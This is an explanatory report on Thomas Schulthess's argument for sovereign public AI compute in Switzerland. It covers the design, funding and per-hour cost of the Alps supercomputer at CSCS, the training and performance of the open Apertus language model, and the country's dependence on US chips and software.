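# Thomas Schulthess's case for sovereign public AI compute

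## Schulthess, his centre and the building of Alps, 2008 to 2024

Thomas Schulthess, the physicist who runs Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, argues that a country needs public infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) that its own researchers can control and keep running. He says Switzerland can be sovereign in AI without being autonomous, meaning that it can stay in control while depending on foreign suppliers.

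He drew that distinction in an interview with the Swiss trade publication Netzwoche, *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026). The infrastructure he has in mind is Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 processors, on which Swiss researchers trained the open language model Apertus in 2025. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) built and operates Alps. CSCS dates from 1991 and belongs to ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology.

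A supercomputer consists of thousands of separate computers, or nodes, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. In Alps, most of the arithmetic happens in graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images, which carry out many simple calculations at once. Weather simulation and the training of AI models both need this kind of calculation. Each GH200 combines one GPU with a conventional processor, and each node contains four GH200s. Compute is the processing capacity that an AI model or a simulation uses, and it is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Alps is a public research supercomputer because the state pays for most of it and scientists apply for time on it, rather than renting time as they would from a commercial cloud.

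### From Oak Ridge to Lugano

Schulthess came to computing through physics. According to the CHPC Conference's speaker biography, *Prof Thomas Schulthess*, he earned his doctorate at ETH Zurich in 1994 with work on surfaces that combined laboratory experiments with supercomputer simulations. He then spent more than ten years at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Teams he led won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for achievement in supercomputing, in 2008 and 2009. They had written scientific programs that could sustain about a petaflop, a million billion calculations per second, in real use.

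Schulthess returned to Zurich in 2008 as professor of computational physics and director of CSCS. In 2013 the centre became the first in Europe to put a GPU-based supercomputer into service: Piz Daint, the predecessor of Alps. CSCS also worked with the national weather service MeteoSwiss, the manufacturer Cray and Nvidia on a forecasting system for GPUs, which has supported forecasts on a one-kilometre grid since 2016. The centre had therefore been buying Nvidia's chips and rewriting scientific software for them for about a decade before demand for language models made them scarce.

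### Why CSCS wanted one machine

The design of Alps goes back to criticism in a 2015 peer review of the centre, which Schulthess recalled in a Computer Weekly interview, *The story behind Alps, Europe’s second largest computer*. The reviewers praised Piz Daint but told CSCS that it now had to deal with large data and complicated scientific workflows.

Piz Daint was poorly suited to that. *Alps, a versatile research infrastructure* (Martinasso, Klein and Schulthess, 2025) describes a machine whose manufacturer delivered hardware and software as one bundle. Software fixes might arrive only with the next monthly or quarterly release. Installing them meant shutting down the whole machine for hours or days, and afterwards scientists often had to rebuild their programs and recheck their results. Everyone also got the same services, whether they simulated galaxies or analysed a stream of measurements.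 Schulthess complained to Computer Weekly that with such a machine "you basically have a hammer" and every problem has to look like a nail.

Around 2018 and 2019 CSCS ran a procurement, which Cray won. Cray was then rebuilding its management software as small independent services, as commercial cloud providers do, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought the company in 2019. *Using Acceleration as a Service (XaaS)*, a slide deck by Bianco, Hoefler and colleagues, including Schulthess, reproduces the plan from October 2019, which was to connect different kinds of processors and storage to a single network and divide the system into specialised clusters.

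They also list the two cases that set the specification. One was weather and climate research, which they regarded as the most complete example of a "big data" problem. MeteoSwiss had until then used a dedicated machine at CSCS, and its forecasts have to arrive on time every day. The other was the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a federal laboratory with large particle accelerators, which needed to run its own user programme on another institution's computer. Martinasso (2025), in *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) with Strong Tenant Separation on a Supercomputer*, explains that PSI was willing to move because an upgrade of its synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays, would increase its data output up to 40 times. PSI's own data centre was at its limit, a new one would be slow and costly to build, and the commercial cloud was too expensive for hundreds of nodes.

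Training a language model was not one of the two cases. Schulthess spoke of a "general purpose supercomputer" when Ulmer (2021) interviewed him for CSCS in March 2021, and he took climate simulation as his example. He cared most about the software and said that without it the new machine "would lose a lot of its value for me".

In 2021, Schulthess expected to install the main Alps system at the end of 2022 and retire Piz Daint by April 2023, but the first GH200 units reached Lugano on 24 January 2024 and the last on 5 June, according to Bianco and colleagues. ETH Zurich's *New research infrastructure* (2024) announced the inauguration on 14 September 2024, and regular operation followed in January 2025. Schulthess has since conceded to Computer Weekly that the cloud-style architecture proved "much more difficult than anybody predicted". The finished machine placed seventh in the world ranking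 of November 2024. Two years later, with an unchanged score of 434.9 petaflops, it was tenth, as Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026) reported.

### How a virtual cluster works

Every node and storage device in Alps has its own endpoint on one high-speed network, Slingshot, with no fixed partitions between them. A virtual cluster is a group of these endpoints that software presents to one community as a dedicated supercomputer. In Netzwoche's *Mehr als ein Supercomputer* (2026), Florian Meyer of ETH Zurich compares the older machines to a single runway where scientists waited for a landing slot, and Alps to an airport with several runways and many terminals.

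Martinasso and colleagues describe how engineers make such a cluster. They label the nodes they want in the machine's management software. The labelled nodes then start from the same bare system image, which holds little more than the core of an operating system and hardware drivers. If a community needs to be separate from the others, the network switches isolate its traffic.

A second layer of software then reads a text file of around 100 lines, which lists the 10 to 20 services the cluster should have, such as storage, logins, health checks and a scheduler that queues users' jobs. The software installs these services on every node. Engineers never change a running cluster by hand. They edit the file and test the change on a small temporary copy of the cluster before rolling it out. The third layer is the one scientists see. It contains their programming tools and containers, which are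 packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, and users can add their own software to it.

Commercial clouds divide their machines too, but mostly through virtualisation, in which software imitates a computer for other programs to run on. This can slow those programs down. CSCS does not use virtualisation, so programs run directly on the hardware.

PSI has taken the idea furthest. Its cluster, Merlin-7, runs on Alps, but PSI's staff configure the operating system, manage the storage and support about 90 research groups. According to Russo (2025), this service launched in the summer of 2025 with PSI as its first customer. MeteoSwiss has two clusters, one for the daily forecast and one for research, on about 100 nodes with an older type of Nvidia GPU.

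Because the borders between clusters are only labels, CSCS can move them. When an engineer relabels some nodes, the second layer reconfigures them and they join another community's cluster. Schulthess told visitors to CSCS in January 2025 that this "elasticity" could serve to prioritise AI work (his slides are in *The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS)*, along with those of his deputy, VandeVondele). Within months, CSCS temporarily enlarged the AI platform so that the training of Apertus would meet its release deadlines, as Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. They add that engineers still move nodes manually. By 2025 the platform for the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, had about 1,300 of the 2,688 GH200 nodes, compared with roughly 600 for the general research platform and 500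 for a climate project.

Elasticity does not add capacity, though. Schulthess told Netzwoche that Alps was practically full from the start, whereas a new machine normally fills up only by the middle of its life. On a full machine, every node given to AI is taken from other users who are waiting for it. The software makes it easier to reassign nodes, but it does not determine whether reassigning them is right.

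Flexibility also requires more staff. Two teams of about 20 engineers each looked after Piz Daint. Martinasso and colleagues count 11 teams and about 100 engineers for the new arrangement, although that total includes power, cooling and security. They acknowledge that faults are harder to trace through so many layers and that a small cluster for a single community can be expensive to maintain.

### Who pays and who gets time

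Most of the money is federal and reaches CSCS through the ETH Domain, which comprises ETH Zurich, EPFL and four national research institutes. Schulthess told Ulmer that the board of the ETH Domain pays for investment and ETH Zurich pays for operation. In 2024 the investment budget was CHF 20 million a year, according to the CSCS fact sheet *An Engine for Innovation and Cutting-Edge Research in Switzerland* (2024). One year's budget would not buy a machine like Alps, but CSCS may carry money over from year to year. Its investments rose from CHF 12.6 million in 2022 to CHF 63.3 million in 2024.

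Schulthess says about 20% of CSCS's funding comes from third parties. CSCS's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025* supports this, listing CHF 13.3 million from third parties in a total income of CHF 65.6 million. The third-party money includes CHF 4.5 million of public money from the federal secretariat for research, without which the share falls to about 13%.

Researchers from any country may compete for free computing time in the User Lab, the centre's programme for academic projects. Outside experts judge each proposal on its scientific merit. In 2025 EPFL and ETH Zurich together used 49% of the User Lab's computing time, and international projects used 9%. This peer review covers only part of Alps. CSCS's *Platforms on Alps* links it to the general research platform, while Merlin-7 is for PSI's staff and their partners, and MeteoSwiss pays for its own share.

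CSCS may do research with companies, which must pay the costs of the collaboration, but it may not sell a commercial service. A firm that wants to run a product has to do so elsewhere. Schulthess's reason, given in Computer Weekly, is that CSCS remains a subsidised centre even when a partner covers the full cost of its project, and "subsidies don't scale". He did not spell out the argument, but it seems to be that a commercial provider can use the income from new customers to build more capacity, whereas if public money covers part of the cost of each hour, more customers mean a larger bill for the state. On a full machine, those customers would also displace the scientists for whom parliament voted the money.

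### What an hour on Alps costs

If all 10,752 GH200 processors ran for all 8,760 hours in a year, they would supply about 94 million GPU-hours, by the author's calculation.

Electricity is the simplest cost to add. In September 2024 Schulthess estimated that keeping Alps running would cost CHF 15 to 20 million, according to Euronews' *Switzerland unveils new supercomputer 'Alps,' already ranked sixth in the world* (2024). In his January 2025 slides, he forecast 90 gigawatt-hours and CHF 20.7 million for that year, or CHF 0.22 per GPU-hour if the whole cost is assigned to the GPUs. CSCS spent only CHF 10.3 million on energy in 2025, or CHF 0.11 per GPU-hour. Schulthess may have budgeted for the worst case, since 90 gigawatt-hours in a year is a constant draw of 10.3 megawatts, slightly more than the 10 megawatts he gives as the machine's power envelope. Cheaper power could also explain part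 of the difference.

The purchase price is less certain. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty* puts it at around CHF 100 million. Schulthess told his visitors in January 2025 that Alps would have cost CHF 400 million if CSCS had not placed the order in 2020.

| Cost | CHF million per year | CHF per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Schulthess's forecast for 2025 | 20.7 | 0.22 |
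| Electricity, actual spending in 2025 | 10.3 | 0.11 |
| Purchase at CHF 100 million, over five years | 20 | 0.21 |
| Purchase at CHF 400 million, over five years | 80 | 0.85 |

With the actual electricity bill, an hour costs about CHF 0.32 at the lower purchase price and CHF 0.96 at the higher one. On Schulthess's figures, ordering early was worth far more than any saving on electricity.

His figure of CHF 400 million deserves some caution. PSI's *Merlin-7* reported in 2025 that Nvidia's chips cost twice what CSCS had agreed to pay. Even if chips had been the whole cost of a CHF 100 million machine, doubling their price would bring it only to 200 million. The two statements may refer to different dates, or Alps may have cost more than 100 million. The accounts suggest it did not cost much more, since CSCS's total investment from 2022 to 2025, including Alps, was CHF 133 million, though it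 had begun paying for the machine before then.

The CHF 0.32 figure excludes staff, maintenance and software licences. CSCS spent CHF 21.8 million on staff in 2025, which would add CHF 0.23 if all of it were charged to Alps. The figure also assumes that users get every possible hour, but nodes fail and updates interrupt work. If only 80% of the hours reached users, the CHF 0.32 would become CHF 0.40. However, part of the electricity and purchase price should be assigned to the more than 1,000 nodes without GPUs and nearly 1,200 GPUs of other types in Alps, which would lower the figure.

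Alps may be in service for less than the assumed five years. After the release of Apertus in September 2025, Bianco and colleagues planned to continue with Alps for "at least 1-2 more years". If CSCS replaced it after three years, a purchase price of CHF 100 million would add CHF 0.35 to the cost of each GPU-hour, up from CHF 0.21 over five years.

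## The case for public AI compute and its test in Apertus, 2023 to 2026

By the end of 2023, training language models had become a main reason for wanting Alps, though CSCS had not specified the machine for that purpose. That December, ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative to develop open AI models on it. By the summer of 2025 the programme had more than 800 researchers and over 20 million GPU-hours a year, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. Those GPU-hours are about a fifth of what the GH200s in Alps could supply in a year.

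The argument for giving researchers so much public compute has four premises, which come from different people:

- Compute on this scale is scarce, and a few companies own most of it. CSCS made this point when it presented the initiative. Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, said that science must take the lead in AI "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations".
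- Researchers without such compute cannot build large models or study how training shapes them. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, who leads the Apertus project with two EPFL professors, says research on the risks of AI needs fully open models. These come with their training data, code and methods, as well as their weights (the numbers a model has learned).
- Public institutions can open their models completely. Martin Jaggi, one of the two EPFL professors, contrasts this with commercial models "developed behind closed doors".
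- A country that builds models keeps the skills to do so, and with them a choice of what to use. Schulthess comes closest to this premise. In the release statement published by Swisscom, he called Apertus "a driver of innovation and a means of strengthening AI expertise", and not a conventional transfer from research to product.

Schulthess also said in July 2025 that "strategic investment in Alps" had made the training possible, and called the machine "purpose-built for AI". That description does not fit its history, and in their engineering paper Schulthess, Coles and colleagues call Alps a general-purpose supercomputer. CSCS had ordered Alps before prices rose, so a country that started planning in 2023 could not have bought the same machine as cheaply.

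### What researchers cannot do without it

Alps is large for a public machine but small compared with the newest private ones. Coles and colleagues note that governments and hyperscalers, the companies that rent out very large data centres, have announced sites with 100,000 GPUs, about nine times as many as Alps. They say cost and engineering difficulty have largely confined the training of large models to the private sector. Universities can rent GPUs too, so the shortage is mostly due to price.

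The strength of the premise also depends on the stage of the work. It is strong for pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text by predicting what comes next, and fairly weak for everything after that. Slides by Bianco and colleagues put pre-training at 99% of the resources a model needs. A much smaller group can adapt a finished model to its own purpose.

Researchers can study a model they have downloaded, but some experiments require control over its training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Apertus*, the model's technical report. They planted passages from old books in the training text, some once and others up to 128 times, to test whether the model could later recite them. They also used a method called Goldfish, which ignores some words when calculating the model's errors, so that the model is less likely to memorize a passage.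 Goldfish largely prevented recitation, even of passages repeated 128 times.

### Training Apertus

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Both models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text is not in English.

A common rule estimates the arithmetic needed as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For the larger model this gives

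6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report 6.74 × 10^24, 7% more than the rule gives. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The usual estimate for attention is 12 × layers × width × sequence length per token. Apertus has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and it trained mostly on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so attention adds about 0.48 × 10^24. This brings the estimate to 6.78 × 10^24, within 1% of the reported figure.

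The training used up to 4,096 GPUs, 38% of the GH200s in Alps. At that scale each GPU processed 723 tokens per second, which works out at 5.8 million GPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens. The technical report gives around 6 million, excluding failures, downtime and the slow early runs. It estimates that a repeat with everything already set up would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. About a third of that machine time would go on overheads. At the CHF 0.32 to 0.96 per GPU-hour worked out earlier, such a run would cost CHF 2.8 to 8.5 million, excluding staff.

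Staff were a large part of the effort. Pre-training lasted from March to early August 2025, and Coles and colleagues trace the early slowdowns mainly to the computer system rather than the model's design. Other scientists' jobs were competing for the same disks, so engineers moved the training text to faster flash storage. Nodes kept crashing because of a fault in the Linux operating system. Its developers had fixed the fault in 2022, but the newest version validated for Alps lacked the fix, so the engineers patched Nvidia's driver instead. Linux also filled GPU memory with cached files until too little remained for the model. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling.

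Many of these faults hardly matter on a small machine. In a later stage of training, programs on the same node sometimes chose the same network port and crashed. If this has a 0.6% chance of happening on one node, the chance of it happening on at least one of 256 nodes is 1 − 0.994^256, or about 79%. The engineers report a figure of 78%, a failure rate that made long runs impractical until they fixed the problem.

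The team tried to speed up training by storing numbers less precisely. This made training about 26% faster, but after some 300 billion tokens the model's errors rose sharply, and the team went back to the slower method.

This is good evidence for what Schulthess says about expertise, since few public centres have had to solve such problems. Other centres also benefit from some of this work, because the engineers traced one slowdown to libfabric, open network software whose version 2.2 contains their fix. However, Nvidia and HPE employees helped with several repairs and are among the paper's authors.

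### The data rules

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so later objections don't affect pages they already have. The Apertus team applied objections retroactively. It fetched the files as they stood in January 2025 for the million English and million non-English sites that supplied the most text, then removed blocked sites from collections going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others, according to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, while the slides by Bianco and colleagues give 10% and 5%.

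The checks sent so many requests from CSCS at once that internet providers took them for an attack. Coles and colleagues feared that the centre's addresses would be blacklisted, which would cut off other scientists.

The rules are stricter than common practice, but they have gaps. If the team could not find a site's robots.txt file, it treated the site as usable. The removal of personal data was also limited. Software replaced the email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers it found with markers, but left names and life stories in the text. The team skipped this step for mathematics and code, where it produced too many false alarms.

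After pre-training, the team taught the model how to answer controversial questions. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter with 11 principles and had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rate possible answers against them on a scale from 1 to 9. Qwen's weights are public, so the team did not have to use Alibaba's own service, but it could not examine Qwen's training data.

### How good the model is

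Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the first version of Apertus with other open models. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, is fully open like Apertus. Meta and Alibaba publish only the weights of their Llama and Qwen models. The scores below are percentages, measured after pre-training.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
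| MMLU, exam questions in English | 65.2 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 83.3 |
| Global-MMLU, exam questions in many languages | 58.2 | 57.4 | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| INCLUDE, regional knowledge in 44 languages | 57.0 | 50.6 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| XCOPA, everyday cause and effect in several languages | 69.8 | 60.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| SwitzerlandQA, questions about Switzerland | 60.2 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

Apertus leads on XCOPA and beats OLMo 2 on the three multilingual tests, but it trails OLMo 2 on English exam questions despite having more than twice as many parameters. The last row, a test of knowledge about Switzerland, is awkward for a national model because Llama, Qwen and the smaller Apertus (62.1%) all score higher than the larger Apertus. The Apertus team wrote that test itself, in English and the four Swiss national languages.

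Haste may explain some of this. The larger model improved on the smaller one by less than usual, and the team suspects that the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training, was too low. The schedule left no time to test other values. Apertus was also weaker in mathematics and coding, where most of its rivals had received extra training with automatically checked answers.

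None of these rivals is a leading commercial model. Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor, told a Swiss audience in May 2026 that Apertus was the best fully open academic model in the world but could not compare with commercial models, because of resources and law. His slides are in Salathé (2026), *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Resources probably matter more than law. EPFL cites a study by the project's leaders in which respecting opt-outs barely reduced performance on everyday tasks and general knowledge, though opt-outs are only one of the legal limits the team accepted.

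The gap remained after the model's first year. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported more than four million downloads but found that weaknesses on key tasks made Apertus less competitive. The web agency Liip has tested Apertus on ZueriCityGPT, its chatbot about the city of Zurich, but chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for the public version, according to the agency's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*. Luna is the smallest model in its family and can take in a million tokens at once, about four times as many as the current Apertus.

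The project replies that it was never trying to match the leading commercial models. Bianco and colleagues, including Schulthess, call Apertus "an AI infrastructure for science" and "a demonstration of capability" in their slides. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), concedes that Apertus is far below its competitors but says the comparison misses the point, because the project trains specialists and gives others a base to build on. This is a fair account of what Alps has shown, since academics can now train a model of this size and document every step. It is less convincing as an argument for sovereignty, because a ministry or company that finds Apertus too weak will still buy from OpenAI. The reply therefore depends on whether others do build on the model.

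### Apertus 1.5 and its users

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026), about a month later than Salathé had announced. It updates the first model, and Liip puts the larger version's additional pre-training at 2 trillion tokens, 13% of the original amount. The new version accepts images and audio, follows instructions better and can reason through a problem before answering. According to its model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, it can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before.

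Salathé's slides list version 2 of Apertus for the winter of 2026/27. The team told the software company ti&m that it plans to publish a new version twice a year. That pace is uncertain because Schulthess and his colleagues expect Alps to soon become too small for pre-training.

Translation is the clearest case for the model so far. The Canton of Ticino uses an adapted version to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*. The head of deep learning at Artificialy told Swissinfo that the company often prefers Apertus for clients' translations, especially between the national languages or when documents are sensitive. The model's command of Romansh, the smallest of those languages, has improved markedly. The language's umbrella organisation, *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), says its own translation system contributed to this.

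These users all want to keep their documents on machines they control, and they work in languages that matter little to large companies. Other open-weight models would also meet the first need, so Apertus stands out for its support of these languages. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, and one of its editors says the newsroom values knowing what it is building on.

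In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton, known for encrypted email, added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant Lumo. Users can choose to send feedback to the researchers. Schlag told Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) that feedback from real use was the one thing open models had lacked. If he is right, public laboratories needed this feedback as well as compute to match companies with millions of customers, which collect it every day.

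### Whether openness needs public compute

Apertus's developers have published its weights, including intermediate versions from training, along with the code and the scripts that rebuild the data. But they were not the first to publish everything. Heise's *Apertus tested* places the model in a small group with OLMo, made by a non-profit institute, and SmolLM, made by the company Hugging Face. Neither needed a national supercomputing centre to be open, so although public institutions can open their models, as the premise holds, this does not set them apart.

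Public compute does affect model size. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, while the largest OLMo in the Apertus comparison has 32 billion and the largest SmolLM has 3 billion. Public compute also affects who decides whether models are published. A company can stop publishing when openness is no longer profitable, and a charity can stop when its donors lose interest, but a state can make publication a condition of the computing time it grants. This supports attaching conditions to public money, which a government could also do with grants for rented GPUs.

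Publishing everything does not guarantee that outsiders can follow it. *Apertus v1.5*, an assessment by the research group AIAL, gives the new version's training data summary 54% for transparency (a C) and 61% for usefulness (a C+). For example, the summary mentions web crawlers without explaining how the team used them. These grades apply only to the summary, and the data and code remain far more open than those of most models.

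### The weather forecast

The other test of Alps for AI is weather forecasting, one of the two uses CSCS designed the machine for. A conventional forecast starts from the latest measurements and simulates the atmosphere by solving physical equations. MeteoSwiss has built a model that learns from past weather instead. Schulthess reports in his April 2026 slides, *Sovereign AI and Data*, that this model is 24 hours ahead of pure simulation in forecasting skill. In the usual sense of such figures, its three-day forecast would be about as accurate as a two-day simulated forecast.

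To train the model, MeteoSwiss had to reconstruct past weather over Switzerland on a one-kilometre grid at ten-minute intervals. It did this by simulating the weather and correcting the results with observations. The new model outperforms simulation but was trained on data that simulation produced, so a centre that gave up simulation for AI would lose its source of training data.

In some ways, this result supports Schulthess's case better than Apertus does. The model outperforms the method MeteoSwiss would otherwise use in an existing public service, and it draws on detailed local data that a foreign company would have little reason to compute. But the evidence is much thinner, because it consists of one figure from the director of the centre that supports the work, whereas anyone can download and test Apertus. Performance could also differ between temperature, wind and rain, which a single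 figure would not show. The model was compared only with simulation, so it is unclear how it would fare against a large technology company's machine-learning forecasts.

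## Why Schulthess says Switzerland can be sovereign but not autonomous, 2021 to 2026

Schulthess does not deny that Alps runs on foreign technology, and the distinction between sovereignty and autonomy in his Netzwoche interview of 31 May 2026 allows for it. The Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH, 2026) similarly equates digital sovereignty with cooperation and freedom of choice, not self-sufficiency.

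In slides for a talk the month before, Schulthess listed four dimensions of sovereign AI:

- Infrastructure: control of data centres, hardware and software.
- Data: storage, processing and training that "abide by ruling law".
- Models: developing and training "local" AI models.
- Operation: keeping the authority to operate, govern and control AI systems.

The slides do not mention autonomy, so its link to sovereignty has to be inferred. All four dimensions concern who decides how a system works and what it is for, and none requires a country to make the parts. On this reading, autonomy would mean needing no foreign supplier, while a centre that buys every chip abroad can still be sovereign, provided it decides what runs on them and could change supplier if it had to.

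### The four dimensions on Alps

| Dimension | What CSCS controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The building in Lugano, the machine and how it is divided among users | The design and supply of the processors and the network |
| Data | Storage and training in Lugano, under Swiss law | The European weather archive in Bologna |
| Models | Apertus, together with ETH Zurich and EPFL | The Chinese model that rated answers during its training |
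| Operation | Who gets computing time and which work comes first | Repairs and updates that need the manufacturers |

Infrastructure is the weakest of the four. Schlag (2026) says CSCS builds and maintains Alps "in close collaboration with HPE and NVIDIA", both US companies. This dependence had practical effects as early as 2020, when the pandemic kept Alps's first four cabinets in the United States. Schulthess told Ulmer that his staff worked on them there in June and July, before the equipment passed its acceptance tests in Lugano that autumn.

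CSCS also keeps some of the data outside Switzerland, in a store for Alps in Bologna. The store is beside the archive of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose data MeteoSwiss uses in its forecasts. "Ruling law" could mean Swiss law or the law of the country where the computer is located. The difference matters a good deal once Swiss researchers train models abroad.

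CSCS has done most to strengthen operation. In January 2024, CSCS (2024) announced a second site for Alps at EPFL in Lausanne, so that weather forecasting could move there if planned power cuts during an electricity shortage hit Lugano. Schulthess said the machine's cloud-style design made this possible, because it lets one service run across several locations.

Owning the machine also protects CSCS from being cut off suddenly, a danger that worries many Swiss critics of US technology. The foundation ICT4Peace (2026) warns that a single foreign jurisdiction can withdraw access to critical services at short notice, leaving users with no recourse at home. BFH gives the example of Microsoft blocking an international prosecutor's email account after US sanctions. A cloud provider can close an account in minutes, whereas if Nvidia and HPE stopped dealing with CSCS, Alps would presumably keep running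 until it needed spare parts or software fixes that only they could supply. CSCS would have more trouble when it wanted to replace Alps.

### American chips and US export rules

CSCS has tried not to rely on Nvidia alone. Schulthess told Computer Weekly that the centre weighed Nvidia against AMD and "in the end, we went for both". Alps has three generations of AMD processors, which software developers can use to make their programs work on either company's chips. That would make it easier to choose AMD next time. But AMD supplies fewer than a tenth of the GPUs in Alps. Having a second supplier gives CSCS more bargaining power with Nvidia, but not with the US government, because AMD is also American.

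In January 2025, Washington came close to limiting how many of these chips Switzerland could buy. Bean explains in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* that the Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion divided the world into three tiers. Companies from the first tier, which contained most close US allies, could have bought as many advanced chips as they liked. Switzerland was in the second tier, which would have faced limits, along with Singapore, Israel, Portugal and Poland. The third tier was for countries such as China.

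The Swiss government objected. According to the Swiss retailer Digitec, economics minister Guy Parmelin argued that the restriction also hurt the United States, because research at ETH Zurich leads to innovations that matter there. The Swiss group CH++ complained in *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* that almost all other European countries were in the first tier. This seems exaggerated, since Portugal and Poland were in the second.

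The limits never applied because the Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect. The law firm O'Melveny names Switzerland among the countries whose purchases would have been capped. Alps already had all its GH200s by June 2024, so the threat was to its successor, though Swissinfo later wrote that the rule had dealt a blow to Swiss AI research.

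A Swiss centre that replaced Nvidia chips with Huawei's could still face US enforcement. Alongside the repeal, O'Melveny reports, the US Commerce Department announced guidance that using certain Huawei AI chips anywhere in the world probably violates US export controls, because Huawei likely developed or made them with American technology.

In November 2026 the US government imposed new restrictions on AI chip exports to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, as Moneycab's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* (2026) reported. The restrictions are meant to stop China from using the chips, so they pose little direct threat to CSCS. Singapore's case is still a warning to Switzerland, which can buy the chips it needs today only because the US government allows it. The two countries were in the same export tier in January 2025 and both escaped the limits that May, but Singapore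 faced new ones 18 months later.

### Replacing HPE's management software

Software offers more room for independence. Engineers use Cray System Management (CSM) to start the nodes of Alps and assign them to virtual clusters. In 2021 Schulthess admitted to Ulmer that "the product we want is not fully developed yet".

In April 2026, Schulthess wrote that CSCS and Cray had shared a simple vision in 2019, but that the first version of CSM, delivered in 2020, turned out to be "monolithic and inflexible". A monolithic program is one large block in which a change to any part can disturb the rest, whereas CSCS had wanted small independent services. "We've been backing out of design flaws ever since," he wrote. He added that HPE, which had bought Cray, was still struggling to support the product, and he blamed the "innovator's dilemma", the tendency of established companies to neglect a new product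 because their existing business depends on an older one.

He also blamed his own centre, CSCS, which had been slow to adopt software-defined infrastructure. The centre began adopting it in 2017, reorganised in 2021 and then needed about two more years to change how its staff worked.

The replacement is OpenCHAMI, an open-source system for managing supercomputers. CSCS founded the project with HPE, the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre and two American partners, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the NERSC computing centre in Berkeley. Dell joined in June 2025 as the second manufacturer, and by April 2026 the members were also talking to Nvidia. Los Alamos planned to move all its CSM machines to OpenCHAMI in 2026, and CSCS plans to move Alps in 2027.

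If the software can run machines from both HPE and Dell, CSCS can compare their offers for its next computer without rebuilding its engineers' everyday tools. The members can also repair faults instead of waiting for HPE. Nobody can withdraw code that is already public, even if a partner leaves, so the American members pose less risk than American chip suppliers.

The move may come near the end of Alps's working life, and would then mainly benefit the system that replaces Alps. The software also has yet to be proven on Alps, where an error could interrupt the national weather forecast.

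The Federal Chancellery, which coordinates the work of the Swiss government, is sceptical of the open-source approach. A spokesperson told Swissinfo that open-source models such as Apertus offer no additional stability, because a worldwide community maintains them voluntarily instead of a single company or institution. This is a weak objection to OpenCHAMI, whose members depend on it to run their own machines, and CSM shows that a single company can also be an unreliable maintainer. The Chancellery argues more convincingly that sovereign technology requires continuous spending on infrastructure and on the staff who maintain it, even when the code is open.

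### Why Schulthess looks to northern Europe

Schulthess's case for going abroad began with climate research. In March 2021 he told Ulmer that climate models able to represent thunderclouds would need a machine 50 times larger than Alps. He expected Alps to draw 5 to 10 megawatts (MW), so the larger machine would draw 250 to 500 MW. "We will never operate computers of 100 MW or more in Switzerland," he said.

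Schulthess said Swiss computing would not move abroad as a result. He thought Switzerland should use its own machines for innovative pilot projects and run large production jobs on a wider network. The first partner was LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that belongs to a consortium of European countries, including Switzerland. He wanted software that worked on both LUMI and the Swiss machine in Lugano, so that scientists would hardly notice where their programs were running.

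He repeated the argument in an interview with the newspaper SonntagsZeitung, which The Swiss Times (2024) reported on 11 February 2024. By then he was drawing the comparison with companies such as Microsoft and Google, whose data centres he estimated at several hundred megawatts. Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre* quotes his reasons for choosing the north. Finland, Norway and Sweden have large reserves of hydroelectric power far from their cities, with power lines that already serve mines and paper mills. LUMI stands in a former paper factory that already had a power supply and cooling.

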